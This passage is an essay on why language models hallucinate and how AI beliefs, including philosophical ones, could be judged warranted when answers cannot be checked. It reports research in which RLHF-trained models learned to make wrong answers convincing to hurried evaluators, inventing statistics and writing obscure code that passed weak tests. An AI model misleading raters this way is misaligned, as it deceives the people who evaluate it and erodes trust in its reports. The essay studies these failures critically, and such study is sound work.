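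Theorists sometimes define truth by the training text as well. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement that belongs to the range of documents from which the training data come. A model trained on Wikipedia then *hallucinates*, or produces falsehoods, if and only if it makes statements that are absent from Wikipedia. This definition has no standard of correctness independent of the text, so it counts a mistake on Wikipedia as a fact and a correction of that mistake as a hallucination.

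### Errors from accurate text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors, and argue that pretraining would still lead to false statements. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

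Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take a mixture of statements, half from the training source and half chosen at random from plausible errors. Use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then:

*error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ*

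The error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are false. The threshold is one divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold in the model and in the training source. If the last two terms are small and the model sorts 10 per cent of the statements wrongly, at least about 20 per cent of its outputs will be false.

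Both terms are small for birthdays. Plausible errors far outnumber valid statements, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly.

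A pretrained model makes more errors on facts that its training data rarely repeats. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model can't work out the missing birthdays because birthdays follow no pattern. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because documents mention them often.

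Other errors come from a poor method. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, used what Lyons would call a different algorithm. It spelled out the word and correctly found one D.

A model that invents a birthday is not always malfunctioning. If a pretrained model has no information about someone's birthday, its best prediction is to give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. When it then has to write a date, it will almost always write a wrong one, even though it is doing exactly what pretraining rewarded. It may not even believe the date it writes, since it gives that date a far lower probability than the sentence implies.

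### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other sometimes gave partial credit.

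Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The usual scoring gives the guesser 70 points and the other model 60, although the guesser gave 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is:

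*c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)*

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper incorrectly gives 2.) If a model is 80 per cent likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70 per cent, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. With this penalty, the guesser in the example falls from 70 points to −20, and the other model stays at 60.

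Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. All four models then gave fewer false answers but also fewer right ones. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method. When the researchers stated in the question that an error would lose 1 point, the method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

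At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. This shows that they were badly overconfident even when the instructions included the penalty for a mistake. Measuring how much of that overconfidence came from developers competing on accuracy would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules.

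### When approval replaces correctness

Human raters can penalize a confident mistake only if they notice it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when they might not. RLHF stands for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", in which developers usually train a program to imitate people's ratings and then reward the language model for responses that the program rates highly.

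The researchers used two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. For the passages, they tried one reward based on people's judgments of similar answers and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human judgments of code to do the same for programming. Because people tended to check programs with a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

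They then paid people to judge whether answers from before and after this training were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passage questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
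| Passage questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely increased. To make the figures for wrong answers comparable, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. So the models had become better at making the same kind of mistake convincing. One model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs sometimes passed all the evaluators' tests.

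When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the difference between what people approved and what was true, rather than from reinforcement learning. Approval can be a good guide to truth when raters know the subject. Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models pick up from text.

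Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and gave people little time to judge the answers. In a 2026 test, Kalai and colleagues found that confident errors persisted in much stronger models, though they also report that hallucination has become much less common since the earliest models. But people didn't judge the answers in that test, so it doesn't show whether approval training still makes wrong answers more persuasive.

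### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a program can check the answers, developers can reward a model for being right about its own chances of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used this reward:

*reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²*

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 1, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, averaging −0.2. If its stated confidence is 0.4, the average reward is 0.16, the highest possible for that answer.

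A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of zero scores exactly 0, which is less than the honest attempt. A model that states its true chance p of being right scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right *and* reporting that likelihood accurately. A different penalty for inaccurate confidence can favour the deliberately wrong answer. With a common logarithmic penalty, the honest attempt at 40 per cent would score about −0.27, and the deliberately wrong answer would still score 0.

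The main experiment used another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions that require information from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They measured *calibration error* by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and finding the average difference between that confidence and the share of answers that were right.

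| Reward and questions | Share right | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness only, same kind of questions | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and calibration, same kind of questions | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness only, six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration, six other sets of questions | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was wrong on 37 per cent of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what we would expect if it stated nearly 100 per cent confidence every time. The new reward nearly removed the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. It helped less on the six other sets of questions, where the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

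A model's answers can be calibrated without being warranted. A model that picks a birthday at random and states a confidence of 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated, but its answer is still a guess. Calibration does let a user separate a model's guesses from its better-supported answers, for example by ignoring every answer with a stated confidence below 0.75. Calibration also depends on the answer key, since a model trained on a key with systematic errors would learn to state high confidence in those errors.

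### What could determine the function

Developers may intend a model to tell the truth but train it with a reward that measures approval, and the model may learn to invent statistics. Proper functionalists disagree about whether the intention, the reward or the learned behavior matters for warrant.

On Plantinga's theory, a faculty's function comes from its design plan, so the developers' intention could be enough to make a model's faculty aimed at truth. Developers who want true answers but reward the ones that win hurried approval would be like the well-meaning but incompetent angel that Boyce and Plantinga describe. Their model's faculties would meet the condition of being aimed at truth but not the condition of good design. However, developers may also want a model that people enjoy using, which may make it unclear what the plan for a particular faculty is.

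A selected-effects theorist would instead ask why training kept a faculty. Training on approval keeps a faculty because it won approval, but the faculty's function can be what it did to win that approval. Hearts spread by helping animals survive, and their function is to pump blood because that is how they helped. Similarly, if a model's habit of checking its sums won approval by making its answers true, the habit could have the function of producing true answers, even though the reward measured only approval. A habit of inventing statistics has no such function, because it wins approval by making answers convincing.

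We therefore can't determine a habit's function from what the reward measures alone. We also need to know how the habit earned the reward. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while correctness hardly changed, so more true answers can't explain most of the gain in approval. But the same models may have kept other habits because they led to true answers.

What a model learns can't determine its function either. If it could, every habit the model learned would be one it was supposed to have, and inventing statistics could never be a fault. What the model learns does affect whether it fulfils its function, though. Two models could earn the same reward for arithmetic, one by learning to add and the other by memorizing the answer key, but only the first would get new sums right.

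Graham's requirement of *reliable* success is harder to meet, because training must have favoured the faculty for producing a high proportion of true results. This is plausible for a model's ability to do arithmetic after long training with an accurate answer key. It is much less plausible for the faculty that produces an answer when the same model is asked for a stranger's birthday.

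## Assessing an AI's beliefs where answers cannot be checked

A model can learn arithmetic from an accurate answer key, but some questions have no answer key, even if they have correct answers. In the philosophy puzzle *Sleeping Beauty*, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? One camp answers one half, because the coin is fair and she already knew that she would wake up. The other answers one third, because in 1,000 repetitions about 500 of the roughly 1,500 wakings would follow heads.

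Anyone can check that count with a simple simulation, and both camps accept it. They disagree about whether her confidence should match the share of wakings or the share of tosses, and no simulation can settle that question. A strong realist can hold that one answer is correct whatever anyone thinks. This view meets the condition of independent correctness, but it gives developers nothing to train a model on or test it against.

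Assessors could use expert opinion instead, but the experts are divided. Masley's *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* reports that 52 per cent of professional philosophers accept or lean towards *physicalism*, roughly the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, so at least 48 per cent do not favour the correct view, whether or not physicalism is true. Experts could also grade how well a model argues, whatever it concludes. But AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* attributes the difficulty of automating philosophy mainly to the lack of a definition precise enough to tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

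People may have to rely on an AI's answers even when they can't check them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them.

### Drawing hands and doing philosophy

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, compared philosophy to drawing hands as a task for AI. Image generators then produced good landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers. Hands take many poses, other objects hide parts of them, and they fill only a small part of most pictures, so the models had few good examples to learn from. Wei Dai didn't think this would be hard to fix in the end, because anyone can see that a hand has six fingers and developers can photograph more hands. He later commented that generated hands had become much better.

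Philosophy has too few good examples too, and a lot of what is called philosophy is unhelpful. But nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, or easily tell whether a model is getting better at it. Wei Dai worries that technology will therefore advance faster than the wisdom to use it, and that people will be defenceless against AI systems that make bad but persuasive arguments.

One reader replied that the problem isn't unique to philosophy, since people also struggle to tell a good economic policy from one that only looks good. The reader concluded that researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding honest and competent answers. Wei Dai answered that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy. This explains why he thinks philosophical mistakes are more dangerous, but it doesn't show that preventing them requires a separate method.

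*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Its methods overlap with theirs, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If so, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post's author wanted this argument to circulate but thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter points out that logic gives mathematicians an explicit, if imperfect, account of their method, and that *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical rule for predicting data that gives more weight to simpler explanations, does something similar for science. The commenter knows of nothing comparable for philosophy.

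Even if Williamson is right that the methods are similar, philosophers still lack a way to check many of their answers. Mathematicians don't usually run experiments either, but a program can check each step of a formal proof. A program could also check a philosopher's proof that four attractive moral principles contradict each other, though it couldn't determine which of the four to give up, which is usually what people want to know.

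### The analogy with human evolution

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay that the research organisation Forethought published in July 2026, is more hopeful. The author puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60 per cent. One of the main arguments compares training with evolution:

1. Natural selection did not favour people for having true philosophical beliefs.
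2. People have philosophical knowledge anyway, because selection gave them intuitions and a general ability to reason.
3. Developers will probably train AI systems more directly for philosophical competence.
4. Therefore, AI systems should eventually be more competent at philosophy than people are.

The first premise is plausible, and Papineau gives a similar account of science. The second depends on which beliefs count as knowledge, and Bentham's Bulldog gives a mixed set of examples. One is that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Nobody can observe this, but it is the simplest extension of well-tested physics. Another is that logical positivism is false. Positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or could be confirmed by observation, and their own principle seems to fail this test. People found this mistake by looking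 for an inconsistency.

Ethics is less straightforward. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we know that *average utilitarianism*, which tells us to maximise average well-being, is wrong. A standard objection is that in a world where everyone is in agony, it would favour creating more people in slightly milder agony. That seems a very good objection, but it relies on an intuition, and it rules out one theory without showing which is right. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know that the answer to Sleeping Beauty is one third, but philosophers who answer one half could claim knowledge with equal confidence. So people seem to have some philosophical knowledge, but the evidence for it is weakest on the disputed questions where an AI's help would be most valuable.

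A different problem with the premise about training is that graders can only reward what they take to be philosophical competence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for human approval, people approved of more answers, but hardly more of the answers were correct. Evolution selected for philosophical competence only indirectly, but it tested our ancestors' reasoning against tigers and food supplies, where success did not depend on persuading a grader. Training a model directly for philosophical competence could therefore do less than evolution did to make its reasoning accurate.

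Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that moral truths may just be truths about what people would value in ideal conditions. If so, it would be unsurprising that people know some of them, and their success would be little evidence about an AI's prospects. The essay replies that the existence of God, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that facts about what people would value are easier for an AI to verify. But nobody can put a person in ideal conditions to see what they would value, and people would disagree about which conditions are ideal.

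Another objection is that an AI without feelings might be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog notes that current models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. But a model trained on human writing would probably agree whether or not it could see why.

### Graders that train better graders

Bentham's Bulldog describes a procedure called the "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers grade AI models on the quality of their reasoning, mostly ignoring whether they agree with the conclusions.
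2. Developers modify the models to earn better grades, until the models are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers can also train several different models in each generation and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

This resembles *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

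The procedure works only if graders can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. People often can. Many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued superbly, though they could never have written his books. But recognizing good work isn't always easier than producing it. A chess player may have to do about as much analysis to confirm that a move is the best available as to find it. Philosophical arguments may be similar, because a good argument has to survive the best objections, and a grader who can't think of them won't know whether it does.

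Small faults in the grading could also grow. Suppose graders mean to reward only soundness but add a fifth of a point for each point of eloquence. An argument with 7 points for soundness and 4 for eloquence gets 7.8, while a less sound one with 6 and 10 gets 8. The next generation learns from the less sound argument and may give eloquence even more weight when it grades, and grades would keep rising as this happened.

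Even perfect grading of skill might not lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on well-being, may argue no better than the ideal Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their effects. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people know many things that consistency alone can't establish, so skill must involve more than consistency. This reply again relies on the premise that people have substantial philosophical knowledge.

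Developers could test the ladder on mathematics by hiding the answers from the graders and checking whether later generations solve more problems. If they don't, it would be foolish to trust the same procedure in ethics, where it might fail even if it worked in mathematics.

### Testing ways of reasoning where answers are known

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed facing that problem head on. In the version that Bentham's Bulldog gives, developers would:

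1. Train several superintelligent AIs to follow different *epistemic constitutions*, or general policies for forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions, for example, while another cares more about simplicity.
2. Compare their results on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Put the philosophical questions to the AIs with the best policies, and trust their answers or some mixture of them.

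Under this proposal, we judge ways of reasoning by their record against an independent standard, which could rule out many of them. For example, if a policy makes an AI bad at forecasting, we have little reason to trust that policy in ethics.

A forecasting test can eliminate unreliable AIs, but it is less good at choosing among those that pass. Imagine three AIs that each make 1,000 forecasts. A and B get 920 right and C gets 800, so the test eliminates C. A and B reason alike except in ethics, where A gives up a general principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, and B gives up the intuition. Their forecasts can't show which of them is right. A's defender might compare moral intuitions to the data that lead a good scientist to give up a theory. B's defender would reject that comparison, and forecasting can't settle their disagreement either.

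Goldman distinguishes reliability from conditional reliability, which means usually reaching true conclusions from true premises. Checkable questions can show that an AI is conditionally reliable, but if its moral premises are false, good reasoning may still lead it to false moral conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right answers may require the right starting intuitions, but expects a superintelligent AI to be free of common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem that is hard to picture. That would help, but people can identify this bias partly because they can count the lives at stake. A wrong intuition that nobody can check in another way could survive both the training and the test.

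### When training produces the endorsement

If nobody can check a model's values against an answer key, we might ask the model whether it agrees with them on reflection. Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses these values after careful thought. It says that endorsement is good for Claude itself, and that values merely imposed by others are likely to be brittle.

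Neither reason depends on Claude's endorsement being evidence that the values are correct. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic says that how much we trust anyone's judgment depends on direct checks and track record. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could have left Claude with mistaken views.

That caution is appropriate because training can produce the endorsement whether or not the values are good. Anthropic says in its announcement of the constitution that Claude also uses the document to write training material and rank possible responses, which can help train later versions. If a later Claude approves of the document, it may be repeating an earlier Claude's rankings. Reflection doesn't remove this problem, just as it didn't help the gamblers who were in reflective equilibrium about their fallacy.

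Suppose a trained model would endorse its values 98 per cent of the time if they were good and 95 per cent if they were bad. Its endorsement is then only 1.03 times as likely if the values are good as if they are bad, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Disagreement is more informative, since it is two and a half times as likely if the values are bad (5 per cent against 2). Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree, and it already collects feedback from current models. A model might also give an *argument* for or against some part of the document, and people can assess that argument on its merits, wherever it came from.

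### When models agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting a conclusion when different models or different procedures reach it. Whether that is wise depends on how often each model is right and whether the models tend to make the same mistakes.

| How the models reach their answers | How often all three agree | How often the agreed answer is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independently | 37% | 93% |
| From a common source half of the time, otherwise independently | 68.5% | 76% |
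| Always from a common source | 100% | 70% |

The common source in this example is also right 70 per cent of the time. When the models always rely on it, asking three is no better than asking one. Independence helps only if the models are right more often than not. If each were right 40 per cent of the time, an answer that three independent models agreed on would be right only about 23 per cent of the time. In philosophy, nobody knows whether 70 or 40 per cent is closer to how often the models are right.

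Wei Dai's comment about hands gives an example of misleading agreement. He showed several leading models of the time a picture containing eight fingers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered that it contained ten. Different companies had trained these three models separately, but all three had presumably learned that people have ten fingers. Newer models may share less obvious errors, which would be harder to notice in philosophy because there is no equally direct way to check the answers.

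Shared text may make models agree about values too. The blogger Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the constitution and discussions of it will end up in the training data of future models, including those of other companies. If another company's model later agrees with Claude about honesty, both may have learned the view from Anthropic. In the ladder procedure, several lines of models could come to agree because the same philosophers graded the first generation.

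Models trained on the same data can share a true belief, such as what the capital of France is, because their sources were right. But most of the evidence for the belief then comes from the quality of those sources, and each additional model that agrees adds little. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models learned from different texts, reason in different ways and have rarely made the same mistakes on checkable questions. It is also stronger if they started with opposite views and came to agree for reasons that people can examine.

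Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If the Sleeping Beauty puzzle has a single right answer, and one model answers one half while another answers one third, at least one of them is wrong.
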